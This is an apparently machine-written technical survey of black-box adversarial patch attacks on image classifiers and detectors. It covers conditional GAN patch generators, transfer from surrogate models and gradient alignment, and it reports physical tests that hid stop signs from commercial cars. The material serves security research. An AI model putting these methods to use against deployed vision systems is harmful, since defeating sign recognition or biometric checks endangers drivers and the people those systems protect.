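# Black-box adversarial patch generation with conditional GANs

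## Adversarial patches, black-box access and conditional GANs

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker has chosen so that a machine-learning model misclassifies the whole image. Most earlier attacks on image classifiers changed each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. A patch changes only its own area, but by as much as the attacker likes, so it can be printed as a sticker. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a standard image classifier of the time, classified the photo as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed their sticker on the table, the same network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

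They made that sticker by running gradient descent on its pixels, with full access to five classifiers, including VGG16. Researchers have since tried to avoid both optimising each patch separately and needing full access to the model. They train a patch generator, a neural network that outputs a finished patch in one forward pass, and use it against a black-box victim model, meaning one whose internals the attacker cannot inspect. The generator is often a conditional generative adversarial network, or conditional GAN. However, researchers use "black-box" for several different situations, and distinguishing them requires some technical background.

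### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

A classifier is a function f that takes an image and returns a list of probabilities, one for each class. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the usual input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so f takes 150,528 numbers and returns 1,000 probabilities. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers f uses to compute these probabilities from the image.

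A loss function measures how wrong the classifier's answer is as a single number. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. The loss is 0 when that probability is 100%, about 0.7 when it is 50%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the classifier's weights.

An attacker changes the image and leaves the weights fixed. To choose the changes, the attacker wants the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of 150,528 numbers, one per colour value. Each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the whole list in one backward pass, but it needs the weights, which owners of commercial systems do not usually release. An attacker who can only submit images and read the outputs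 would have to change the values one at a time, resubmitting the image after each change, to approximate the gradient.

### The patch equation

Pasting a patch onto an image is simple arithmetic:

x' = (1 - m) * x + m * p

Here x is the original image and p is the patch, padded to the size of the image. The mask m is a grid of the same size with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere, and * multiplies position by position. The patched image x' equals p where the mask is one and x everywhere else. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) used this form to build the *ImageNet-Patch* benchmark from ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels, each covering about 5% of the image.

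Pasting the patch is a differentiable operation, and training a generator depends on this. The gradient of the loss with respect to p is the gradient with respect to x', multiplied by the mask. If a network G produced p, backpropagation continues from the patch into the weights of G, so the classifier's loss can be used to train G. A sticker will not always be in the same place or at the same angle, so Brown and colleagues randomly moved, scaled and rotated the patch before each pasting and averaged the loss over the results, a method called expectation over transformation.

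The attacker also has to choose between an untargeted and a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants f(x') ≠ y, where y is the true label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants f(x') = t, where t is a class the attacker picked. This notation is adapted to patches from *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif et al., 2023). An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy for y and a targeted attack lowers it for t, so the two differ in code by a label and a sign. Targeted attacks are considerably harder, though. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao et al., 2022) explains that an untargeted attack can cross the nearest boundary between classes, whereas a targeted one has to reach a particular class even when it is far away.

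### Levels of access

| Level | What the attacker sees while building the attack | What the attacker needs at use |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The victim's weights and gradients | The victim's gradients again for each new patch |
| Semi-white-box | The victim's gradients, while training the generator | The trained generator only |
| Query-based black-box | The victim's outputs on images the attacker submits | The finished patch; a new one usually costs new queries |
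| Transfer-only black-box | The gradients of surrogate models, and nothing from the victim | The finished patch or the generator; the victim appears only in the final test |

A surrogate model is one that the attacker has full access to and uses in place of the victim model. Brown and colleagues tried this in 2017, when they trained a patch on four ImageNet classifiers and tested it on a fifth that they had not used in training.

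The term "semi-whitebox" comes from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. Their system, AdvGAN, makes faint changes to the whole image instead of producing patches, but many patch generators share its layout. They observed that a trained generator can attack new images without further access to the victim model. This is convenient, but it doesn't help an attacker who never had the victim's gradients, because they could not have trained the generator.

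Query-based attacks find patches in different ways. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to choose the position and texture of small patches based on the victim's responses. They reported success rates above 99% on ImageNet, with patches covering 3% of the image in untargeted attacks and 10% on average in targeted ones. *BB-Patch* (2024) trains a patch using estimates of the victim's loss. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) searches through the images of a ready-made GAN without gradients or a surrogate model.

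Distillation falls between query-based and transfer attacks. The attacker trains a surrogate to imitate the victim's outputs, then uses the surrogate's gradients to attack it. Xiao and colleagues compared a static version, which trained the surrogate once on ordinary images, with a dynamic version, which kept querying the victim with the generator's newest adversarial images and updated the surrogate to match. Against a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the static version had a success rate of 10.3% and the dynamic version 78.5%. These results date from 2018 and concern faint changes to the whole image rather than patches, but the gap suggests that continued queries can make an attack much more effective. An attack that depends on them counts as query-based here, even though its gradients come from a surrogate.

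Other authors define these categories differently. The 2022 survey by Wang and colleagues classes both query-based and transfer attacks as "black-box". Guesmi and colleagues call transfer attacks "grey-box", and the 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, puts black-box evasion and transferability under separate headings. Readers can therefore infer very little about the attacker's access from the word "black-box" in an abstract.

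### GANs and conditional GANs

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into an image. The discriminator D looks at an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Both work on the same quantity:

min_G max_D  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 - D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real images x in the first term and over noise z in the second. D is trained to make the sum large by giving real images a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0. G is trained to make it small by producing images that D classifies as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare G to counterfeiters and D to the police. Training alternates between the two, and in the ideal case it ends with fakes so good that D can only output one half for every image. Early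 in training, however, the fakes are crude, and D gives them probabilities so close to 0 that the second term is nearly flat and G gets hardly any gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

A plain GAN offers no say in what comes out. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, added an extra input y and gave it to both networks:

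min_G max_D  E[log D(x|y)] + E[log(1 - D(G(z|y)))]

In their experiment with handwritten digits, y was the class label, written as ten numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. D also needs the label as input so that it can reject a realistic 3 when the label is 7. Otherwise, G could ignore the label and produce a realistic 3 every time.

Nothing in either formula makes a classifier fail. For that, Xiao and colleagues added an adversarial loss:

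L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge

L_adv is the classifier's loss for the target class on the altered image, L_GAN is the GAN loss from above, and L_hinge penalises changes beyond a set size. The constants α and β set the balance between these terms. Gradients from the discriminator now push G's output towards realism, while gradients from the classifier push it towards misclassification. The discriminator belongs to the attacker, so its gradients are always available. It may also help the attack. On handwritten digits, AdvGAN's success rate was 98.3% with the GAN term and 91.1% without it. This result may not carry over to patches, because there is no limit on how much a patch can change the pixels it covers.

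*Comparing Generative Adversarial Network Techniques for Image Creation and Modification* (2018) lists labels, text and images as possible inputs for y. Three kinds of input matter for patches.

A generator that takes the target class as input can produce patches for many targets. For example, an attacker can input "toaster" to get a toaster patch. This differs from a generator trained towards a single fixed class, where the class appears only in the loss and each new target requires another round of training.

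A seed patch is an ordinary picture that the generator alters into an adversarial patch resembling it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) feed a seed patch to their generator and add loss terms that penalise any difference between the seed and the generated patch.

The generator can also receive the image to be attacked, as AdvGAN's does, and tailor its output to that image. This gives the generator more information, but the attacker must have the image before making the patch, which suits a digital attack much better than a sticker on a wall.

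Generators that turn one image into another often use the design from *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015). The network shrinks its input to a coarse summary, then enlarges that summary while copying fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

### Grad-CAM and the choice of position

Attackers must also choose where to place the mask m. Some use Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced to explain a classifier's decisions. The last convolutional layer of an image network outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map responds to some visual pattern and roughly preserves where in the picture it occurred. Grad-CAM weights each map by the gradient of one class's score with respect to that map, averaged over positions. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, which leaves a coarse heat map of the regions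 that support that class. For VGG16, the heat map has 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Because the method needs gradients, an attacker without access to the victim model has to run it on a surrogate. Kazoom and colleagues use a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and centre the patch on the heat map's peak.

### Counting successes

The targeted success rate is the share of patched images that the victim assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The untargeted success rate is the share that it misclassifies in any way. Suppose an attacker puts a "toaster" patch on 100 photographs, none of which shows a toaster, and that the victim had classified 75 of them correctly before the attack. Invented but plausible results might look like this:

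| Victim's answer with the patch | Right before (75) | Wrong before (25) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Toaster" | 27 | 13 | 40 |
| Another wrong class | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| The correct class | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Over all 100 images, the targeted rate is 40% and the untargeted rate is 70%. The untargeted rate overstates the attack's effect, because a patch that did nothing would still have scored 25%. Over the 75 images that the victim classified correctly without a patch, the untargeted rate is 60% (45 of 75) and the targeted rate is 36% (27 of 75). Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, build in this correction by defining a benign sample as one that the model can classify correctly. The correction matters on ImageNet, where the classifiers that Kazoom and colleagues attacked had accuracies between about 74% and 83% before any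 patch was applied, so they already misclassified roughly a fifth of the images.

The two rates can also differ sharply. Pintor and colleagues tested their ten patches on three classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which uses attacked images to make a model more resistant. These models lost about as much accuracy as ordinary ones, but they almost never predicted the target class. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to occlusion, since any square pasted over a photograph can hide the object in it. Occlusion is a less likely explanation for targeted success, because a blank square seldom causes a classifier to label a banana as a toaster.

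### Following the gradients

A success rate of 99% is unsurprising if the attacker trained the patch through the victim model, but would be striking if the attacker had never used the victim. Papers do not always make clear which happened. A "frozen" victim has fixed weights, but gradients can still pass through it. Using a surrogate does not rule out training through the victim either, because an attacker can choose the patch's position with a surrogate's Grad-CAM map and still train its pixels through the victim. We therefore need to know which model each system backpropagated the adversarial loss through.

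## Patches optimised pixel by pixel, and how they fare on unseen models

The simplest way to make a patch is to run gradient descent on its pixels, without a generator. Researchers usually compare patch generators with this method, so a generator's patches have to outperform directly optimised ones on models whose gradients were not used to make them.

### The method of Brown et al.

Brown and colleagues look for the patch p̂ that solves

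p̂ = arg max_p  E_{x,l,r} [ log P(t | A(p, x, l, r)) ]

A is the pasting step from the patch equation, where r is the patch's rotation and scale and l is its position. P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class t, so the attack lowers the cross-entropy for t. E is the average from expectation over transformation. It is also taken over the training images x, so the patch does not depend on any one background and the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance.

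Nobody can average over every image and every angle, so the training uses random samples. Pintor and colleagues wrote the loop out when they made ImageNet-Patch:

1. Fill the patch with random pixel values.
2. Take a training image, draw a random rotation and shift, and paste the patch accordingly.
3. Run the patched image through the classifier, compute the loss for the target class and backpropagate it to the pixels of the patch.
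4. Do the same for the other training images and add up the gradients.
5. Move every pixel a step against its summed gradient, then go back to step 2.

Rotation and scaling only blend neighbouring pixel values, so gradients pass through them as easily as through the pasting.

To train one patch on several models, the attacker adds up their losses:

min_p  E_{l,r} [ Σ_m Σ_j L_m(A(p, x_j, l, r), t) ]

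L_m is the cross-entropy of model m, and j indexes the training images. The sum gives the most weight to models that the patch has not yet fooled. Suppose three classifiers give "toaster" probabilities of 90%, 50% and 1%. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a classifier's raw score for the target is P - 1, so the three gradients have magnitudes of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. A patch that has already fooled the first classifier therefore keeps changing until it also fools the third, if it can. Pintor and colleagues used 20 training images, three models and 5,000 rounds, so each patch took 300,000 forward and backward passes, which a trained generator avoids.

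In 2017, Brown and colleagues tested three kinds of patch. They trained and tested the first on a single classifier. They trained the second on five classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) and averaged its success over those five. They trained the third on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster. They tested each patch size on 400 random images, placing the patch at random positions, and the trained patches did far better than the toaster picture.

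Brown and colleagues plotted success rates against patch size without stating the values. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) puts their white-box result at about 90% success for a patch covering about 10% of the image. A patch disguised to resemble a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign needed about 35% of the image for a similar result. Neither paper gives a rate for the held-out classifier. Brown and colleagues say only that a reliable black-box patch for any image and position has to be much larger than an untargeted white-box change to one image. They also do not name the held-out classifier. If it was VGG16 or VGG19, the test would have been fairly easy for a patch trained on the other, because the two are versions of one design.

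### LaVAN: a smaller patch for one model

Karmon and colleagues investigated how small a patch could be if it only had to work digitally. Their patch measured 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area, and did not cover the main object. They attacked Inception v3 with full access to its gradients. Their loss raises the network's raw score for the target class and lowers the score of whichever class currently scores highest.

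In the first version, each patch was optimised for one image and one position. In about three-quarters of attempts, the network predicted the target class with at least 90% confidence. Moving the patch by one pixel made the network predict the original class again.

The second version draws a new image and a new position at every step, as Brown and colleagues do, which restores robustness to position. It still leaves out random scaling and rotation, and each patch works only on the network that supplied its gradients. With pixels kept within the range of a normal image, the target class ranked first in 74.1% of tests on new images. Keeping the patches small therefore meant giving up scaling, rotation and transfer, and probably some success too.

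The choice of target also made a large difference. The average probability of "baseball" was above 0.9 for most kinds of photograph with the "baseball" patch, while the average for "volcano" rarely passed 0.3 with the "volcano" patch. A targeted success rate therefore depends partly on which targets the researchers picked.

Karmon and colleagues also questioned Brown and colleagues' explanation of their patch. ImageNet classifiers have to choose one label for a picture that may contain several things, so Brown and colleagues argued that these networks learn to pick out the most salient object, and that a patch fools them by being more salient than anything real. If so, one might expect patches to transfer well, since all such classifiers learn the same task. Karmon and colleagues ran gradient steps on whole patched images until the true class returned, then looked for the 42 by 42 window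 with the largest changes. It overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases, and in under 1% by another measure. A randomly placed window would overlap a patch in the corner roughly 3% of the time. This counts against the salience explanation but doesn't refute it, because the region where a decision is easiest to reverse may not be the one that caused it.

### Ten patches and 127 models

ImageNet-Patch is a much larger test of transfer. In 2022, Pintor and colleagues trained its ten patches, each for a different target class, on three surrogates: AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. They pasted every patch onto 5,000 images and ran the results through 127 models, the three surrogates among them. They gave detailed figures for fifteen:

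| Model | Role | Targeted success | Target class among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Surrogate | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| ResNet18 | Surrogate | 43.1% | 73.9% |
| AlexNet | Surrogate | 25.6% | 50.4% |
| Inception v3 | Unseen | 10.6% | 31.7% |
| GoogLeNet | Unseen | 9.0% | 32.6% |
| MobileNet | Unseen | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Three models trained with altered images | Unseen | 2.0–9.3% | 10.4–24.1% |
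| Three models trained on more data | Unseen | 0.8–10.4% | 7.3–35.7% |
| Three adversarially trained models | Unseen | 0.3–0.5% | 1.7–2.6% |

The average targeted success is 43% on the surrogates and 4% on the twelve unseen models. The last column shows that the patches still have some effect on unseen models. On GoogLeNet, the target class reached the top five in about a third of the images but seldom came first. A patch transfers better when the victim's gradients align more closely with the surrogates'. Here they seem aligned enough to raise the target class's score, but usually not enough to rank it first.

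The loss of accuracy transferred better than the targeted misclassification. Inception v3's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 41.2%, and GoogLeNet's from 69.7% to 46.9%. Occlusion does not explain the whole drop, because Pintor and colleagues found that the optimised patches reduced accuracy more than random ones did.

An attacker with larger patches and better surrogates would probably have done better than 4% on unseen models. The patches tested covered only 5% of the image, half of what Brown and colleagues needed even with white-box access, and AlexNet and SqueezeNet were weak classifiers by 2022.

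### Newer measurements, and weak baselines

Recent studies mostly use direct optimisation as a baseline. *CAAP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacked palmprint recognition, which identifies people by the lines of their palms for payments and door access. The seven victim models were four general image networks and three designed for palmprints (CompNet, CCNet and CO3Net). One baseline, Patch-PGD, is plain gradient descent on the patch's pixels with a limit on their values.

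They first trained a patch on each model and tried it on the others, and plotted the results as a grid of sources against targets for each of four attacks. Patch-PGD had the weakest and most uneven transfer of the four. They then trained each patch on six models together and tested it on the seventh. The table gives the success rates for Patch-PGD, for an earlier attack called CSPA that uses a cross-shaped patch, and for CAAP, their own cross-shaped attack:

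| Unseen model | Patch-PGD | CSPA | CAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 87.05% | 96.28% | 89.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 73.52% | 84.75% | 85.30% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 30.17% | 83.67% | 96.53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.17% | 43.75% | 92.97% |
| CO3Net | 13.61% | 96.60% | 96.70% |
| CompNet | 12.22% | 96.98% | 98.71% |
| CCNet | 0.17% | 41.45% | 79.25% |

Liu and colleagues do not say whether these rates are targeted or untargeted, but they are almost certainly untargeted. Even with full access to VGG-16, none of their attacks reached its target in more than 10.44% of cases, far below the rates in the first row.

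Patch-PGD averages 34% here, but its rate ranges from almost nothing to 87% depending on the victim, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one. Including related models in the ensemble did not prevent low rates. Whenever a palmprint network was the victim, the other two were among the six surrogates, and the rate still never passed 14%.

CAAP also runs gradient descent on the pixels of a single reusable patch, but it adds the cross shape, simulated camera noise, a loss on the features of a separate palmprint network, and a small network that adjusts the patch's position, angle, size and brightness for each image. Most of the improvement came from the adjustment network, which alone raised success from between 36% and 64% to between 90% and 98% in a white-box test on the three palmprint networks. A printed sticker cannot be readjusted for each image, so some of the advantage may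 exist only in digital tests. Even so, the gap between the two columns is a reason for caution with papers on generators, because a generator that beats Patch-PGD has beaten a weak version of direct optimisation. A careful version might do as well as the generator.

Patch size can put the baseline at a disadvantage too. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four attacks on a ResNet18 traffic-sign classifier, and the patch of Brown and colleagues came last. That patch was given 24 by 24 pixels in a 128 by 128 image, or 3.5% of the area. The comparison also provides little evidence about transfer, because both this patch and the paper's own attack used the ResNet18's gradients.

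### Commercial systems

Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on Demitasse, an image-recognition phone app they had not used in training. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They thought the result might be weak because they had not adjusted the colours for printing. Two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs made in black-box mode. The car misread the signs consistently in real driving, but the attack was shown on only one commercial system.

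Unlike an ImageNet classifier, a car's software has to find a sign before it can read it, so it uses an object detector, which locates and labels several objects at once. A patch made for classifiers may do nothing to a detector. *DPatch* (2018) shows an example in which Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, still recognises every object correctly with the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues in the picture. Attacks on traffic signs therefore train their patches on detectors, often to hide the sign.

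Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such hiding attacks on four cars of model years 2023 and 2024, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. They chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the three published attacks that had already transferred between models in the physical world. They trained each on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and used nothing from the cars, which made the attacks transfer-only. They drove the cars at 5 mph past stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a parking structure, in sunshine. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

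Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. Wang and colleagues tested each combination three times. Two succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

Poor reimplementation is unlikely to explain why the attacks had so few successes. None of the three had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them, and their versions reached 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% on the original surrogates, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE never succeeded despite having the highest rate, 89.8%, while RP2, with the lowest at 18.9%, was one of the two that did. Both successes involved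 the stop sign and the same car, and no attack hid the speed limit sign from that car.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because of what the cars do after detecting a sign. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars stored the sign and its position until they had passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch must work at every moment when the car could detect it. If a patch had a 90% chance of working at each of 20 such moments, and the moments were independent, it would work at all 20 only 12% of the time. Neighbouring video frames are similar, so the true figure would be higher, but the loss can still be severe. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks on this basis, some with white-box success between about 50% and 90% fell to 6.6% or less. Liu and colleagues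 used a much more lenient rule in their physical tests on palms, counting an attack as successful if it worked in one of 20 photographs.

But this memory cannot explain the whole pattern. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and two attacks fooled a car that had it. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own detectors probably also matter, but Wang and colleagues could not inspect those detectors. Their estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands when they had tested only one model from each of four.

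These were attempts to hide a sign, so the 6.67% can't be used as an estimate for targeted misclassification. The same memory would help an attacker who wants a car to register a sign that isn't there, because the car would store a single false detection until it had passed the spot. Wang and colleagues derived this mathematically, but their road tests covered only hiding attacks.

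## Why a surrogate's gradients can stand in for the victim's

In a transfer-only attack, an attacker who cannot compute the victim's gradients can use a surrogate's gradients for gradient descent instead. A short calculation shows when the finished patch will also work on the victim, at least for small changes.

### The victim's gain

Let M_v be the victim's target margin, which is its raw score for the target class t minus its highest raw score for any other class. The victim answers t when M_v is above zero. If the attacker changes the patch by a small amount δ, the margin becomes

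M_v(x + δ) ≈ M_v(x) + g_v · δ

g_v is the gradient of M_v with respect to the pixels under the mask. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Gradients outside the patch don't matter, because δ is zero there.

The attacker doesn't know g_v, so they take a step of length ε along g_s, the gradient of the surrogate's margin:

δ = ε g_s / ‖g_s‖

gain = g_v · δ = ε ‖g_v‖ cos θ

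The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with access to the victim would step along g_v and gain ε ‖g_v‖, the most a step of that length can achieve. The transfer attack gains cos θ times as much. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the same result for the victim's loss and calls cos θ "gradient alignment".

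Suppose the patch has two pixels and the surrogate's gradient is (1, 2). A step of length 1 along it changes the pixels by (0.45, 0.89). The effect depends on the victim:

| Victim's gradient | Cosine | Gain from the surrogate's step | Gain from the victim's own best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.8 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| (2, -1) | 0 | 0 | 2.24 |
| (1, -2) | -0.6 | -1.34 | 2.24 |

For the first victim, the gain is 2 × 0.45 + 1 × 0.89 = 1.79. If its margin must rise by 2.0 before it outputs t, the step has to be 2.0 / 1.79 = 1.12 long, compared with 0.89 along the victim's own gradient. For the second victim, the gain on one pixel cancels the loss on the other, so a longer step doesn't help. For the third, the surrogate's step makes the attack worse.

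The gain also depends on ‖g_v‖, which the choice of surrogate does not affect. If the victim's scores barely respond to pixel changes, even a perfectly aligned step achieves little. Demontis and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights during training (regularisation) shrank a model's gradients and made the model harder to fool.

### Longer steps, and where the linear account fails

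Attacks that must stay invisible limit how much each pixel can change. A common limit, used by Wang and colleagues in their 2026 review of transfer attacks, is 16 of the 255 brightness levels. A patch is visible anyway, so each of its pixels can change to black or white, whichever is farther, and that is always at least half the brightness range.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an invisible change to all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture has a Euclidean length of at most about 24. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has only 7,500 values, but it can make a change with a maximum length between 43 and 87, depending on the pixels it replaces. This larger change can help compensate for a surrogate whose gradient is poorly aligned with the victim's. However, only the part of the gradient under the mask affects the patch. If the victim's gradient were spread evenly over the image, that part would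 be 22% as long as the whole, which would more than cancel the advantage of the larger change. This is one reason to place a patch where the model is sensitive.

The exact angle between the gradients matters less than the example suggests, because pixel limits apply to each value separately. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to 1 does best to change each by the full amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The signs of (1, 2) and (2, 1) are the same, so the surrogate's step gains 3, as much as the victim's own. If the victim's gradient were (2, -1), the surrogate's step would still gain 1, while a step along the surrogate's exact gradient would gain 0. The two models therefore need to agree mainly on which way to change the pixels that affect the victim's output most.

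All of this assumes that the margin changes linearly with the pixels, but moving a pixel by half its range is a large change. Demontis and colleagues note that the approximation can hold for larger changes only if the model's function is nearly linear. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a photograph of an anemone fish. Liu and colleagues moved the image along VGG-16's gradient in the direction that should have made the correct answer more likely. The classifiers they tested stopped giving the correct answer much sooner than when the image moved in a random direction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient changing direction along the way.

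Attackers therefore take many small steps and recompute the surrogate's gradient after each. The victim's total gain is then roughly the sum of the inner products at every step:

total gain ≈ Σ_k g_v(x_k) · δ_k

where x_k is the patched image before step k. The two models have to stay reasonably aligned along the whole path, and good alignment at the start does not guarantee this.

Some attacks transfer even when the victim has no useful gradient. Demontis and colleagues attacked random forests, which combine many decision trees and whose output changes in jumps. On handwritten digits, attacks built on most other models fooled the forests with small changes to the images. For example, one tree separated 8s from 9s by checking whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

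### Tests of gradient alignment

To test their formula, Demontis and colleagues trained six kinds of model, from linear classifiers to small neural networks, to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They made a more complex and a less complex version of each, where complexity means how freely a model can fit its training data. Surrogates and victims each had 5,900 training images, with none in common, and the attacker sent no queries to the victim.

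The higher the cosine between the surrogate's and victim's gradients, the closer the transferred attack came to the error rate of a white-box attack, and the correlation was statistically significant. The less complex version of a model was also usually the better surrogate, even with only 20% of the training data. Demontis and colleagues explain that a complex model's loss changes more when the model is trained on a different sample of images, so an attack can exploit a weakness that only that model has. They got similar results when they disguised Android malware by adding up to 30 features to each app.

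The classifiers in these experiments were small and had two classes, so every wrong answer was the attacker's target. The results therefore can't show why a victim picks one particular wrong class out of 1,000. The finding about complexity applies only within one kind of model, so it does not imply that a small network such as SqueezeNet is a good surrogate for a large one. An attacker also cannot choose a surrogate by measuring alignment, because that requires the victim's gradients.

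In 2016, Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of three ResNets, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 on ImageNet and described them as almost orthogonal. The average cosine for each pair of models was between 0.01 and 0.04, far below the 0.8 in the worked example.

Yet untargeted attacks transferred well between the same models. Liu and colleagues took 100 photographs that all five models classified correctly and altered them using one model's gradients at a time. The changes averaged about 23 brightness levels. The other models then classified only 5% to 39% of the photographs correctly, compared with 67% to 86% when the change was random noise of about the same size.

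The formula can partly reconcile these results. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so 0.02 is several times the chance level, although the real chance level is probably somewhat higher because neighbouring pixels tend to have related gradients. With a cosine of 0.02, the step would need to be 50 times as long as a white-box step, and Liu and colleagues did find that transfer required much larger changes. Changes of 1.2 to 1.6 levels always fooled the model that supplied the gradients, but the other models still classified 84% to 100% of those images correctly.

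They also plotted the region in which each model classified the anemone fish correctly. The edges of these regions nearly coincided, and for all five models the edge was closer along VGG-16's gradient than in a random direction. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that models can have similar class boundaries even when their gradients at the starting image look almost unrelated.

### Why the target label seldom transfers

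Targeted attacks by Liu and colleagues succeeded on the surrogate every time, but the other models gave the target label in only 0% to 4% of cases. With larger changes, of about 31 levels, the range was still only 0% to 5%.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives one particular wrong label, and different models tend to give different wrong labels. When Liu and colleagues made untargeted adversarial images with VGG-16's gradient, pairs of models that were both fooled gave the same wrong label only 13% to 35% of the time.

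The target label may not appear anywhere in the direction of the attack. Liu and colleagues examined a plane through the space of images, spanned by VGG-16's gradient for the anemone fish and a random direction. No model produced more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in that plane. An attacker who follows a single gradient in a straight line will therefore miss most targets, however far they go. Such one-step targeted attacks produced the chosen label in at most 1% of cases, even on the model that supplied the gradient.

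Ensembles helped considerably. Liu and colleagues optimised each image over many steps against four of the models and tested it on the fifth:

| Unseen model | Targeted success | Target class among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 86% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 88% |
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 87% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 32% |

The attack probably worked best on the ResNets because the surrogates included two close relatives of each. The results for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet better indicate how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar victim, and they are still well above those from single surrogates. The changes were larger here, at about 30 levels, but that doesn't explain the improvement, because single-surrogate attacks at 31 levels did worse.

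Averaging gradients explains some of the improvement. Suppose every pair of models has cosine c. The average of k surrogate gradients, each scaled to length 1, then has this cosine with the victim's gradient:

c √( k / (1 + (k - 1) c) )

For c = 0.02 and k = 4, this is 0.039, almost twice the alignment of one surrogate, because the parts of the gradients that the models don't share partly cancel. But this doubling cannot fully explain the ensemble's benefit, because when Liu and colleagues took just one step along the ensemble's gradient, the unseen model gave the target label in no more than 1% of cases. The benefit must come mostly from the many later steps, during which the image has to keep working against all four models at once.

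They also sent targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image classifier, without using its answers to improve the images. They judged subjectively that Clarifai's labels were close to the target for 18% of the images made with an ensemble, compared with 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone. Its labels were unrelated to the original picture for 76% of the ensemble images and 57% of the VGG-16 images.

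### Features that different models learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that separately trained models are aligned because of their training data. Images contain faint patterns that predict the correct label but that people don't notice. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that helps, so different models learn similar ones, and an attack that alters those patterns will affect them all.

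They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled +1 and -1, a feature is useful if its value goes with the label on average:

E[ y f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

E[ min_{δ in Δ(x)} y f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes. A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second, so it helps the model on ordinary images, but an attacker can change it to make the model fail.

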